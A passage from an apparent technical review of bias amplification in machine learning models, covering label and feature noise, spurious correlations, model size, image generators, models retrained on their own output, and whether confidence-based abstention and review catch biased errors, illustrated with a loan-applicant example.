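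### Noise in the labels and in the features

Training one model on two groups can narrow the accuracy gap between them, even when one group has many more wrong labels. Subramonian and colleagues found this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits colored red or green at random. They trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, after flipping 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. When they trained a separate network on each color, the two networks had quite different accuracy. The gap between colors was much smaller when they trained a single network on both.

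In their theory, label noise adds to a model's error in proportion to the amount of noise. It adds 0.025V to the error of the separate red model and 0.125V to that of the green one, a gap of 0.1V, where V depends on the features and the size of the model. The shared model learns from both sets of labels, and the cleaner red labels help it classify green digits, so the gap nearly disappears.

This worked because the same rule applied to both colors and the wrong labels were random. A lender with one careless branch might benefit similarly from pooling its records. It would not benefit if loan officers had consistently recorded people from one area as worse borrowers than they were, because a model would learn that pattern as if it were true. Unequal label noise can also widen the gap. In the simulations where the groups had different correct weights, it did so for large models with about as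 many features as examples.

Noise in the features can cause unequal errors between groups even if it affects everyone equally. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) proves this for linear regression with unlimited data. In its example, a model predicts each person's true score from a noisy version of it. One group is twice as large as the other. The average score is 1 in the larger group and 4 in the smaller, with variances of 0.5 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1 for everyone.

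The most accurate straight line is

prediction = (8/11) × noisy score + 6/11

Its slope is less than 1 because some of the variation in the noisy scores is meaningless, so the line pulls everyone toward the overall average of 2. The smaller group is further from that average and is affected more:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Average prediction | 1.27 | 3.45 |
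| Average squared error | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Here the line underestimates the smaller group by 0.55 on average. If that group had the lower scores, the line would overestimate it instead, so feature noise does not always bias decisions against a minority.

Telling the model who belongs to which group removes the average underestimate, but the model then relies less on the noisy score and more on group membership. Two people from different groups with the same noisy score get predictions 1.8 points apart. A postcode can have the same effect. If the lender's income figures are unreliable, using postcodes can make predictions more accurate overall, so the model may use our applicant's postcode even though her own finances are sound.

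More records would not solve this, but more accurate income figures would help. The excess weight on weak features, by contrast, shrinks as the training set grows. Khani and Liang also added noise to real data, which widened the gap in squared error between racial groups in predictions of crime rates and law-school grades. The noise did not widen the gap between men and women at law school, whose averages and variances were similar.

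### Spurious features and model size

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that a larger model can serve minorities worse, even though it can learn more complicated rules. They trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where blond men are rare, and gave each group equal weight in training, whatever its size. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. For wide networks, that rate rose above 60%, even as average error fell.

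Their explanation is that large models can memorize exceptions, and that training favors solutions with fewer exceptions to memorize. In one of their simulations, 300 of the 3,000 examples go against a spurious pattern. A rule based on the spurious features is right about nearly all the others, so it leaves about 300 exceptions. The real features are much noisier, and the best rule based on them gets about 16% of examples wrong, which leaves about 480 exceptions.

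A large model therefore tends to follow the spurious features and memorize the 300 exceptions. This gives perfect accuracy on the training data but does not help with new people who don't fit the pattern. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions, so if training gives the minority extra weight, it does better by using the real features. The best small model in the simulation had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large ones. When exactly half the examples went against the pattern, larger models did better.

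Giving minority examples extra weight stops working in a large model because, once the model fits every example, the weighting no longer affects which solution training reaches. Sagawa and colleagues had more success discarding majority examples until the groups were the same size. This left 3.4% of the CelebA data, but a wide network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Their proof is narrower than these experiments because it requires the majority group to make up at least 99.95% of the examples.

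Other results on model size are mixed. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger pretrained networks generally help the worst group only when developers also balance the classes in a suitable way. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared four sizes of network on seven datasets. The larger networks tended to be slightly more accurate overall, but they were not consistently more accurate for the disadvantaged group. Bell and Sagun found that widening ResNet-18 removed most of the amplification, but their groups were balanced. Larger models also helped in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation when the groups were balanced. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a larger model without knowing how the groups and features are distributed.

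Tuning a model for accuracy can also increase its reliance on spurious features. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression with a penalty on large weights. To measure reliance, they keep the background of a picture, replace the object in front of it with an unrelated one, and check whether the output still follows the original label. With enough data and no penalty, the model does not rely on the background on average. But they prove that the penalty with the lowest error on new data of the same kind falls in a range where reliance is above zero and increases with the penalty. A developer who chose the most accurate setting would therefore get a model that relies somewhat on the background, and would probably not notice.

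### When a model learns the spurious feature before the real one

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for a model to learn a spurious feature first:

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s is the strength of the spurious feature, β_c is the strength of the real one, and α is the share of examples that follow the spurious pattern. Those examples push the model toward the spurious feature and the rest push it away, so the net push is α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. If 95% of examples follow the pattern, the condition holds once the spurious feature is about 1.1 times as strong as the real one. At 75% the spurious feature must be more than twice as strong, and at 50% the condition can never hold.

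When the condition holds, early training puts minority examples on the wrong side of the decision boundary, on average over random starting weights. The proof does not establish how long this lasts. Fazla and Hashemi also do not define the two strengths, so a lender could not use the formula to check a postcode. They show the expected pattern in a network trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. The network's response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than its response to the birds.

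Their proof treats the network as if its weights barely moved from their starting values, which makes training close to a linear problem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids this simplification for a two-layer network. In its data, the correct label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, which no weighted sum of the inputs can express. A third input matches the label for the majority and is its opposite for the minority.

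They prove that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority's examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples have little further effect on the weights, and the real rule remains suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% for the majority and zero for the minority, even when there is enough data to learn the real rule if the third input were absent. The linear theories do not capture how learning one feature holds back another.

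However, the proof assumes that the minority's share shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule without forgetting the spurious one. The network in the proof also has only two layers, far fewer than most image networks.

### Applying the theory to real models

Simplified models can show that a cause is sufficient. Khani and Liang's proof, for example, shows that unequal errors can arise even when data quality is equal and records are plentiful. But the numbers may not hold for a large network. Subramonian and colleagues note that models like theirs often cannot learn even a single unit of a nonlinear network, so amplification may work differently in such networks. Their formulas also assume roughly bell-shaped data with no missing features, but loan files often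 have gaps.

No theory yet lets a developer calculate from a training set how biased the resulting model will be. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, describes fairness work as trial and error for this reason. Developers measure the bias after training, try a correction and measure again.

The theories also predict each group's errors but not the model's confidence when it makes them, which uncertainty-based review depends on. In the simplest case, a model relies entirely on a spurious feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and its probabilities are calibrated. It will be 95% confident about everyone, including the 5% it gets wrong, so none of its errors will fall inside a review band of 0.40 to 0.60. If the feature matches only 55% of the time, every case will fall inside the band. A strong spurious correlation is therefore harder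 for a reviewer to catch than a weak one, and by Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a model is also more likely to learn it first.

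## Controlled experiments on image and language models

Controlled experiments are a compromise between theories of bias amplification, which rely on simplified data, and records of real lending or hiring, which contain biases that nobody can measure exactly. Researchers plant a correlation of known strength in real pictures or text, train an ordinary model, and check whether the correlation is stronger in the model's output than in the training data. In the standard example, Hall and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation, the size of the network, the amount of data and the length of training.

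### Planting a link of known strength

Hall and colleagues used standard collections of small pictures, including clothing (Fashion MNIST) and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100). They randomly labeled half the categories positive and half negative, so a network might have to learn that trousers are positive and coats are negative. They created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows but easy to recognize, and a network trained to detect it correctly classified 100% of the clothing pictures and 96% of those in CIFAR-100.

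The parameter ε sets the strength of the link between group and label. Positive pictures are inverted with probability 1/2 − ε, and negative pictures with probability 1/2 + ε. When ε is 0, inversion carries no information about the label. When it is 0.3, 20% of positive pictures and 80% of negative ones are inverted. When it is 0.5, inversion fully determines the label. For each value of ε, Hall and colleagues trained 20 networks, each with a different random split of the categories. They scored the networks with Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure, using new pictures that had the same planted link.

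The networks did not amplify bias when ε was 0. Amplification grew with the bias in the data, peaked at an intermediate level, and fell again as the link became total. The peak came at a weaker link for CIFAR-100 than for clothing. With a total link, the CIFAR-100 networks slightly reduced the bias, probably because they sometimes failed to recognize an inverted picture.

A simple calculation helps explain the peak. Suppose a network ignores the objects and looks only at inversion, calling every inverted picture negative and every other picture positive:

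| ε | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 95% | 0.05 |

Amplification should be greatest for correlations of intermediate strength, because a network gains little accuracy from using a weak correlation and has little room to exaggerate a strong one.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, found no such peak. They trained networks on handwritten digits whose colors matched the digit 90%, 95% or 99% of the time. Their measure, scaled bias amplification, rose from 0.26 to 0.61 to 1.07, probably because their test digits did not follow the color pattern in the training data. In Hall and colleagues' experiment, a network that only reproduced the planted link scored zero. With Dwivedi and colleagues' digits, any reliance on color raises the score, even if it is no greater than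 the training data would justify. That reliance also reduced accuracy on the test digits, which fell from 82.5% to 25.5% as the training link grew stronger.

The scaled measure also ignores the direction of the change, so a model that reduces a bias can score the same as one that amplifies it. This makes some results hard to interpret. Dwivedi and colleagues trained networks to recognize gender in CelebA photographs, with lipstick as a misleading clue. An existing correction method called BAdd raised accuracy for people who went against the lipstick pattern from 89.1% to 93.0%, but its scaled amplification was 1.39, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. The network may have overcorrected, but the unsigned score can't show whether it did.

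### When the group is easier to recognize than the label

Inversion is much easier to recognize than the difference between a coat and a dress, so Hall and colleagues tested whether this difference in difficulty explained the amplification. They blended pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, such as an airplane and a bird. The first picture determined the label and the second determined the group. They could make one picture fainter and the other clearer to change how hard each was to recognize, without changing the correlation between label and group.

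When the group picture was faint, the networks reduced the bias in the data. The amplification score began to rise once the group picture was the clearer of the two signals, and it became positive as the picture grew clearer still. The same correlation can therefore lead a network to amplify or reduce bias, depending on which signal is easier to learn.

Fazla and Hashemi's condition for learning a spurious feature first also depends on how strong that feature is relative to the real one. When ε is 0.3, the spurious feature must be about 1.7 times as strong.

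If the result carries over to lending, our applicant has reason to worry, because her application form states her postcode, while a model has to infer her ability to repay from many imperfect clues. But a lender would struggle to check how easily its model can recognize a protected group. As Hall and colleagues point out, this might mean building a model that predicts a sensitive attribute such as race, which many developers want to avoid.

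### Whether to stop early or train for longer

Bachoc and colleagues advise training for longer, but Subramonian and colleagues predict that longer training worsens amplification in large models. Hall and colleagues tracked amplification throughout training and found some support for both.

They trained a network with 110 layers on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs, with ε at 0.3. Amplification was strongest early in training. The network quickly became accurate on pictures that followed the planted pattern, but its accuracy on the others started very low and improved slowly. Amplification declined as the network learned to recognize the objects, then rose slightly near the end. It also seemed to rise a little each time the training schedule reduced the step size.

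The long decline supports Bachoc and colleagues. Hall and colleagues also used new pictures, so memorization cannot explain the improvement. The early phase matches Fazla and Hashemi's proof that training can initially make a model worse for the minority. The rise at the end is closer to what Subramonian and colleagues predict, though it was small compared with the earlier decline.

The theories lead to different advice because they describe different problems. Bachoc and colleagues consider a minority that needs time to catch up. Subramonian and colleagues' results do not require a small minority or a misleading shortcut. In their setting, longer training probably fits noise more than it corrects an early mistake. Their measure can also worsen while accuracy improves for both groups.

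Stopping training early can also be better when the label is easier to recognize than the group. Hall and colleagues showed this by swapping the label and the group, so that the network predicted whether a picture was inverted and the object in the picture determined the group. Early in training, the network's predictions were less biased than the data, but most of that difference disappeared as training continued.

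Overall accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training. With ε at 0.3, a network that uses only inversion is right 80% of the time, so a developer who stopped at 80% could not tell from that figure whether the network had learned anything about the objects. Tracking accuracy separately for cases that follow the pattern and cases that go against it would show whether it had.

### Model size and the amount of data

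Hall and colleagues found that bias amplification was high in their smallest networks, lowest at an intermediate size, and higher again in the largest. This pattern appeared both when they varied the number of layers from 8 to 110 and when they varied the width of the layers. Amplification was also lowest at an intermediate level of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

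Their explanation is that a small network has to rely on the feature that is easiest to recognize, here inversion. A large network can recognize both the object and the inversion, and it uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident. The explanation for small networks agrees with Bachoc and colleagues' finding that the minority needed the most extra training in the smallest network. The explanation for large networks resembles the finding that large networks can do worse on their worst group, reported by Sagawa and colleagues, who attributed this to memorized exceptions.

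Subramonian and colleagues predict almost an upside-down V, with the peak at the size where a shared model's error on new cases jumps. Hall and colleagues saw no such jump, since accuracy on new pictures kept improving with both depth and width. Their networks may all have been larger than the size at which it occurs. The findings may therefore differ because the studies covered different ranges of sizes and used different measures. A lender can't use either result to choose a model size.

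Hall and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100, adjusting the number of epochs so that each network received the same number of updates. With more data, accuracy rose steadily, but amplification rose and then fell. They suggest that a network trained on very little data learns chance patterns and misses the planted link, so it has nothing to amplify. Low amplification in such a network is therefore not a sign that the model is good.

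Hall and colleagues recommend limiting amplification by testing different model sizes, weight decay settings and training lengths on held-out data, as developers already do to improve accuracy. The two goals can conflict, since the weight decay that minimized amplification in their experiment was nearly three times as strong as the one that maximized accuracy.

This advice also requires group labels and enough held-out cases from the minority. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting spurious correlations when data are scarce and the correlation is very strong, as is common in medicine. Earlier evaluations had often used held-out data with plenty of minority cases. Delzer and Bender kept the same strong correlation in the held-out data and found that the shortage of minority cases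 made tuning unreliable. If 99% of 200 held-out cases follow the pattern, only two go against it, so the minority's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing between settings.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistently effective method in their comparison. It alters training pictures just enough to change the model's prediction, which can reveal what the model relies on. It then adds altered pictures to the training data to break the spurious link. It was also the only correction method they tested that did not need group labels. An automated tool for finding the groups struggled when the minority was very small or the features were complex.

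### Overconfidence is a weak warning sign

Hall and colleagues measured overconfidence as the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and found that it was only weakly linked to bias amplification. The two increased together in larger networks, but in smaller ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose. A lender that checks only whether its model is overconfident might therefore miss bias amplification.

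Other changes also moved amplification and overconfidence in different directions. A stronger planted link made the task easier and the networks less overconfident, even over the range where it increased amplification. Very small training sets made the networks more overconfident but reduced amplification.

Like any overall measure of calibration, the check can also miss a problem confined to cases that go against the pattern. If large networks use group membership to become more confident, as Hall and colleagues suggest, some of the networks' biased errors may fall well outside a review band, though Hall and colleagues did not test this directly.

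### Image generators: captions, prompts and settings

Image generators seem to provide some of the clearest examples of amplification, but much of it can come from an unfair comparison. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written prompts and has public training data. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the gender balance of these pictures with that of training pictures whose captions named the occupation. They measured amplification as the increase in distance from an even split, so going from 25% women to 10% counts as 15 percentage points.

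The generated pictures were 12.57 points further from an even gender split on average. But the prompts did not mention gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. People writing captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the female mechanics had captions that gave their gender, compared with 30% of the male mechanics. Captions that mention gender therefore tend to come with less stereotypical pictures. Among engineers, women appeared in 40% of the pictures whose captions mentioned gender, 10% of those whose captions did not, and 10% of the generated pictures.

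Seshadri and colleagues then compared the generated pictures with training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts:

| Training pictures used for comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts and without gender words | 4.35 |

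When they used the original captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the model's amplification, because a prompt asking for a female mechanic almost guarantees a picture of a woman. Captions without gender words are a fairer test, and for those amplification was 2.05 points, still far below 12.57.

The amplification that remained after both adjustments to the comparison varied a lot between prompts. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in the occupation and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" them. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations whose majority gender differed between the training and generated pictures, so their averages do not cover every change the model made. The explanation does not help a user whose short prompt produces nine men for every woman, but it suggests that changing how captions describe people might help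 more than changing the training method.

*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same trained image generator can amplify or reduce a bias depending on the settings used to produce a picture. These generators, called diffusion models, start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. One setting, the guidance scale, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt or category. In models trained on data with a planted bias, low guidance could produce less bias than the training data contained, and high guidance produced more. Roos and colleagues suggest that strong guidance pushes each picture toward the average for its category, and the average follows the stereotype.

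Roos and colleagues found that the number of steps also affects bias. As they varied it, the share of Stable Diffusion's portraits of lawyers that fit the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. Picture quality stopped improving before the bias stopped rising, so a developer might be able to reduce the bias slightly by using fewer steps, with little loss of quality. They did not estimate the gender balance among lawyers in the training data, so the result doesn't show whether the model amplified the bias. Like the decision threshold in Wang and Russakovsky's analysis, these settings can change the measured bias without retraining the model.

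### Language models trained on their own output

Claims that language models amplify bias also depend on what researchers compare the models with. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that studies typically find larger biases in these models than in their training data or the people who wrote it. Their article comments on other people's experiments, and one of the studies it cites, by Bianchi and colleagues, is about image generators. As Roos and colleagues point out, that study compared generated pictures with real-world statistics, which cannot show whether a model amplified the bias in its training data or copied it.

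Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a more controlled test of whether bias gets worse when new language models learn from the output of older ones. This is increasingly common as more text on the internet comes from language models. Proskurina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 short biographies written by people, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training data for the next round. The researchers repeated this process five times.

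In some runs the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, and in others it wrote a new one after seeing three examples. Some runs kept training the same model, while others started again from an earlier version each round. After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The bias score, which uses the accuracy-gap sense of amplification, summarizes the percentage-point differences in accuracy between men's and women's biographies across professions, giving large differences more weight.

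| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued biographies, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| New biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Continued biographies, restarted model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
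| New biographies, restarted model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Repeated training alone does not explain the increase in the gap. Training repeatedly on human biographies left the gap at or below its starting level, while every score after training on model-written text was above that level.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the model's general abilities collapse. The first-round results support this. When the same model kept training on continued biographies, the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round, the MMLU score had fallen to 32.1%, but it also fell to 34.6% with human text alone. They also note that the model became better at predicting its training text, but this is weaker evidence because that text changed every round and a model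 should be good at predicting its own writing.

The gap fell back to 13.5 in one run, but that may be because the model became worse for everyone. Its MMLU score had dropped to 24.6%, about chance level with four options, and its accuracy at recognizing professions had fallen from 80.1% to 71.7%.

The accuracy gap between men and women changed sharply for some professions. In the run that reached 19.4, the model started out about 9 points less accurate for male nurses than for female nurses and ended up 43 points less accurate. For attorneys, the gap in men's favor grew from 21 points to 49. The changes did not always follow stereotypes, since the model also became much worse at recognizing male filmmakers. In another run, the gap for fashion models went from 34 points in favor of men to 26 points in favor of women in a single round. Because the swings are this large and there are no error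 bars, the general increase is more convincing than the result for any one profession or round. Larger models may also behave differently.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* that training on human preferences can also amplify a bias if the biased answers tend to be better.

### Separating gender from its surroundings

Tests of gender bias often use photographs in which men and women appear in different settings, so a model may respond to the setting rather than to gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four widely used collections of such photographs. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the collection. A classifier given only the background, with the person blacked out, was correct 58% to 66% of the time.

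They then made small changes to the photographs and measured the bias of models that answer questions about pictures. A typical question was "Is this person selfish?", and the bias score was the difference between how often a model answered yes for men and for women. Slightly blurring the background changed one model's score by 166% on one collection. Hiding 10% of the objects changed that model's score by an average of 20%. Changes in lighting, which is only weakly related to gender in most of these collections, usually had little effect.

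Percentages like these can exaggerate small differences. A 166% change could mean that a gap of 2 percentage points grew to 5.3, or that it became 1.3 points in the other direction. Hirota and colleagues excluded cases where the original gap was almost zero, which reduces but does not remove the problem. They recommend reporting how much a bias score changes when the surroundings change, since nobody can realistically remove every difference between photographs of men and women.

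Hall and colleagues avoided this difficulty by inverting randomly chosen pictures within each label, so the groups did not differ in other ways. This makes their results easier to interpret but less realistic, because groups in real life differ in many other ways. Whether a model's response to those differences counts as a measurement error depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher may want to know whether the model responds to gender or to a kitchen in the background, but that distinction matters less for an applicant judged by a proxy such as her postcode.

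## Benchmark tests: do uncertain cases contain the biased errors?

Uncertainty-based review can correct a biased decision only if the model was unsure about it. How many biased errors the model was unsure about depends partly on how the bias arose. The two examples below use invented lenders and a review threshold of 0.8 bits, which gives a review band from 0.24 to 0.76, much wider than the 0.40 to 0.60 used so far. In log-odds, the band runs from about -1.14 to 1.14.

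### Two illustrations

In the first example, our loan applicant's finances contribute +1.0 log-odds (rounded down slightly from before), which alone would give her a 73% chance of repaying. The model then subtracts a penalty for her postcode.

| Postcode weight | Total log-odds | Predicted chance of repaying | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | 73% | 0.84 bits | Approval, with review |
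| −0.5 | +0.5 | 62% | 0.96 bits | Approval, with review |
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.96 bits | Refusal, with review |
| −3.0 | −2.0 | 12% | 0.53 bits | Refusal, no review |

Once the penalty exceeds about 2.14, her file drops out of the band and no loan officer sees it, so review can miss the error because the amplification is stronger. The lender could widen the band to include her at 12%, but it would then have to review everyone with a score between 12% and 88%.

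The second illustration uses the lender with weak features again, where 75% of borrowers repay and the distance between the classes is 0.5. The lender's model gives no feature too much weight but still approves almost everyone, as Leino and colleagues' Proposition 1 implies. About 62% of the defaulters it wrongly approves fall inside the band, so a loan officer would have a chance to catch most of them.

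However, the band contains about 48% of all applicants. Reviewing 48% of files at random would catch about 48% of these errors, so the entropy threshold is only modestly better than chance. The narrower band of 0.40 to 0.60 contains 7% of applicants and about a tenth of these errors.

### What happens to the worst group when a model abstains

The key test on trained models comes from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). Jones, Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks on five datasets, each with a known misleading feature. They then made the networks abstain on more and more of their least confident predictions and measured accuracy on the remaining cases.

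| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy as the model abstained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung, from chest X-rays | A support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
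| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Each group combined a label with the presence or absence of the misleading feature. In CelebA, for instance, models tended to do worst on the group of blond men, who made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but on CelebA it lowered accuracy for the worst group. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this drop. Within that group, the network was right more often on the cases it abstained on than on the cases it kept, so a reviewer who checked only the uncertain cases would have missed a disproportionate share of the group's errors.

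Abstention helped every group on MultiNLI, but not equally. When the model abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The error rate fell by less than a third for the worst group and by more than three-quarters for the next worst, and the accuracy gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

The X-ray results show how a confident error could leave a patient undiagnosed. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube or other device, who may not yet have been diagnosed or treated. If the network predicts no fluid with high confidence, uncertainty-based review would not send the X-ray to a radiologist.

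These groups are a severe test because they are partly defined by the correct answer. A gender shortcut points to the wrong answer for every blond man, whereas a lender's data on one neighborhood would include many people whose predictions the postcode does not change. But the problem also occurs with other kinds of groups and with numeric predictions. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) studied predictions of annual medical expenses. Abstaining on uncertain cases improved predictions for women, who were the majority, and worsened them for men.

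### Why confidence can point the wrong way

Jones and colleagues explain these results with a quantity called the margin, which combines the model's confidence with whether it was right. They define confidence as

c = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the model gives to its own prediction. The margin is +c if the prediction is correct and −c if it is wrong. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin, and a close call has a margin near zero. Abstaining below a confidence threshold τ removes the cases with margins between −τ and τ, which leaves an accuracy of

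A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

where F(z) is the share of margins below z.

They prove that if the margins have a symmetric distribution that meets a technical condition, as bell curves do, then whether abstaining more raises or lowers accuracy on a group depends only on the starting accuracy. Accuracy rises steadily as the model abstains more if the model is right about at least half of the group before it abstains, and falls steadily otherwise. The table below applies the formula to two invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

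| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Abstaining below 88% confidence | Abstaining below 98% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 69% | 82% | 91% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 23% |

In the second group, most margins are negative, so removing the uncertain cases leaves mainly confident errors. The same threshold can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in the other, and if the first group is much larger, average accuracy will still rise.

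The theorem fits CelebA, where the network was right about fewer than half of the worst group. It does not cover Waterbirds or the X-rays, where the network was right about more than half of the worst group but the margins were lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors. Accuracy for these groups first rose and then fell as the network abstained more, so a starting accuracy above one half does not guarantee that abstention will help.

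Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three newer models that classify pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. The results on Waterbirds follow the same rule. The models did better when the descriptions named 200 bird species than when they used only "waterbird" or "landbird". The table gives each model's highest group error rate among the pictures it still classified.

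| Model | Descriptions | Deciding about 90% | Deciding about 80% | Deciding about 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | Species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP | Species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP | Species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP | Two classes | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | Two classes | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP | Two classes | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

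Abstaining reduced the highest error rate when that rate started below 50% and increased it when it started above 50%. Overall error fell in all six rows. The confidence score was the gap between the model's two highest class scores. On a two-class task, this gap ranks pictures exactly as entropy does, so an entropy threshold would give the same result.

Sahoo and colleagues also found that part of this confidence came from the background. They pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. When they used the species descriptions, switching between land and water changed the confidence score about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. A picture can therefore get a confident score partly because the background matches the bird. Our applicant's model might similarly be more confident about people whose finances and postcode point to the same outcome.

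### Comparing abstention with an even-handed rule

Even when abstention helps every group, it may help some much more than others. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with an imaginary "group-agnostic reference". At each threshold, the reference keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions as the model, but these are chosen at random, without regard to group.

Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 60 of the 100 people in a small group and 810 of the 900 others. It then abstains on its less confident predictions, keeping 600 correct ones and 50 wrong ones, so overall accuracy rises from 87% to 92%. The reference would apply the same overall rates to each group, keeping 69% of the correct predictions and 38% of the wrong ones. In the small group, that would leave about 41 correct and 15 wrong, an accuracy of 73%. If the model instead kept 30 correct and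 20 wrong predictions in the small group, accuracy there would stay at 60%, while the other group's would rise from 90% to 95%.

On all five datasets, the models did substantially worse than the reference for the worst group. Jones and colleagues also proved that matching it is difficult. When the model is right about more than half of each group, matching the reference at every threshold requires

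f(others) / f(worst) ≤ error rate of others / error rate of worst

where f is the density of cases exactly at the point of complete uncertainty. In the example the error rates are 10% and 40%, so the small group would need at least four times the density of near coin-flips. The more unequal the errors are to begin with, the harder this is to satisfy. It rarely held in their simulations.

The newer models did better in some settings. When OpenAI CLIP used the species descriptions and decided about 80% of pictures, its highest group error rate was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference. Sahoo and colleagues found a clear excess of this kind in five of six combinations of model and description on Waterbirds, but none on NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of object photographed in six contexts. Abstention therefore does not always favor the groups that were already doing well, though all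 these groups are backgrounds and contexts rather than groups of people.

A group can also have both many uncertain cases and many confident errors. On Waterbirds, with the species descriptions, the models' coverage of one group was 13 to 22 percentage points below their overall coverage. Sargeant and colleagues expect something similar in lending, where missing or noisy credit histories may send some groups to manual review more often. More frequent review gives a group more chances of correction, but it doesn't show that the reviewer sees the group's worst errors.

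### When a confidence threshold works

Abstention was much more even in a study of school mathematics. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested three models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and checks how much its predictions vary. Deferring the most uncertain 20% of predictions to a teacher would raise accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

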